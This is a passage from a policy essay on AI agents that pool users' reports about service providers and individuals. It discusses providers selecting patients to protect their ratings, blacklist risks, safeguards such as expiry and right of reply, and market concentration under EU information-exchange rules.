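Established practices may protect their records by turning away patients who are likely to heal slowly. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove and colleagues, found that after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing surgeons' and hospitals' death rates for heart bypass operations, providers shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. Comparing each practice only with others that treat similar patients would reduce this incentive, but it requires more medical details. Agents could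 also report each time a practice refuses a patient, which reviews rarely record.

### Reports that become blacklists

In 2009 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office seized a secret database on 3,213 construction workers, which more than 40 companies had used to vet job applicants. Some workers were in it because they had raised safety concerns. Agents acting for employers or landlords could build something similar without anyone planning it, by reporting each bad experience with a worker or tenant.

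Sharing makes one bad judgement much more damaging. Suppose ten landlords each have a 50% chance of refusing a tenant. All ten will refuse about once in a thousand cases if they decide independently, but half the time if they all follow the same report.

Shared records about people can be useful. The European Commission's guidelines describe lenders that pool information about their customers, which helps new lenders judge risk and enter the market. Such records need safeguards, and each has a cost:

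- Expiry gives people a second chance. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act makes credit bureaus and tenant-screening companies drop most negative entries after seven years. But expiry also hides patterns, such as a tenant who damages one flat every few years.
- A right of reply lets people correct mistakes, but a therapist often can't answer a complaint without disclosing the patient's condition. If the pool publishes only totals, there is no single report to answer.
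- A ban on reports about private persons protects tenants, babysitters and people who buy a used car. The pool could enforce it by accepting only registered businesses as rated parties. The seller of a car then couldn't use the pool to warn others about a buyer who made threats.

A ban would still leave solo therapists in the pool of shared data, because patients need to compare therapists. Solo therapists would need the right of reply and the expiry date more than large practices would.

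### One company with the largest pool

Shahidi and colleagues expect that if agent companies must build their own AI models to succeed, the market for agents will become about as concentrated as the market for models. A company whose agents served most of the town could charge practices for better placement or demand discounts for its own users, and few practices could refuse. Its larger pool of data would also let it give better advice, especially on rare choices such as physiotherapy, and so attract more users.

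European rules on information exchange do little to stop the largest company from pooling its own users' outcomes, because under the Commission's guidelines, a company that uses data from its own platform isn't exchanging information with competitors. But two smaller rivals that wanted to combine their users' outcomes would have to check that they were allowed to.

The guidelines address joint pools that cover much of a market and exclude competitors. Giving competitors fair and non-discriminatory access can reduce the concern, and the pool may charge them a fee or require newcomers to contribute data. Separate rules on dominant companies might force the largest agent company to open its own pool, but European courts require this only in exceptional circumstances. A regulator that forced the pool open could admit other agent companies and keep sellers out, though each additional company with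 access would make it harder to stop prices from reaching sellers.
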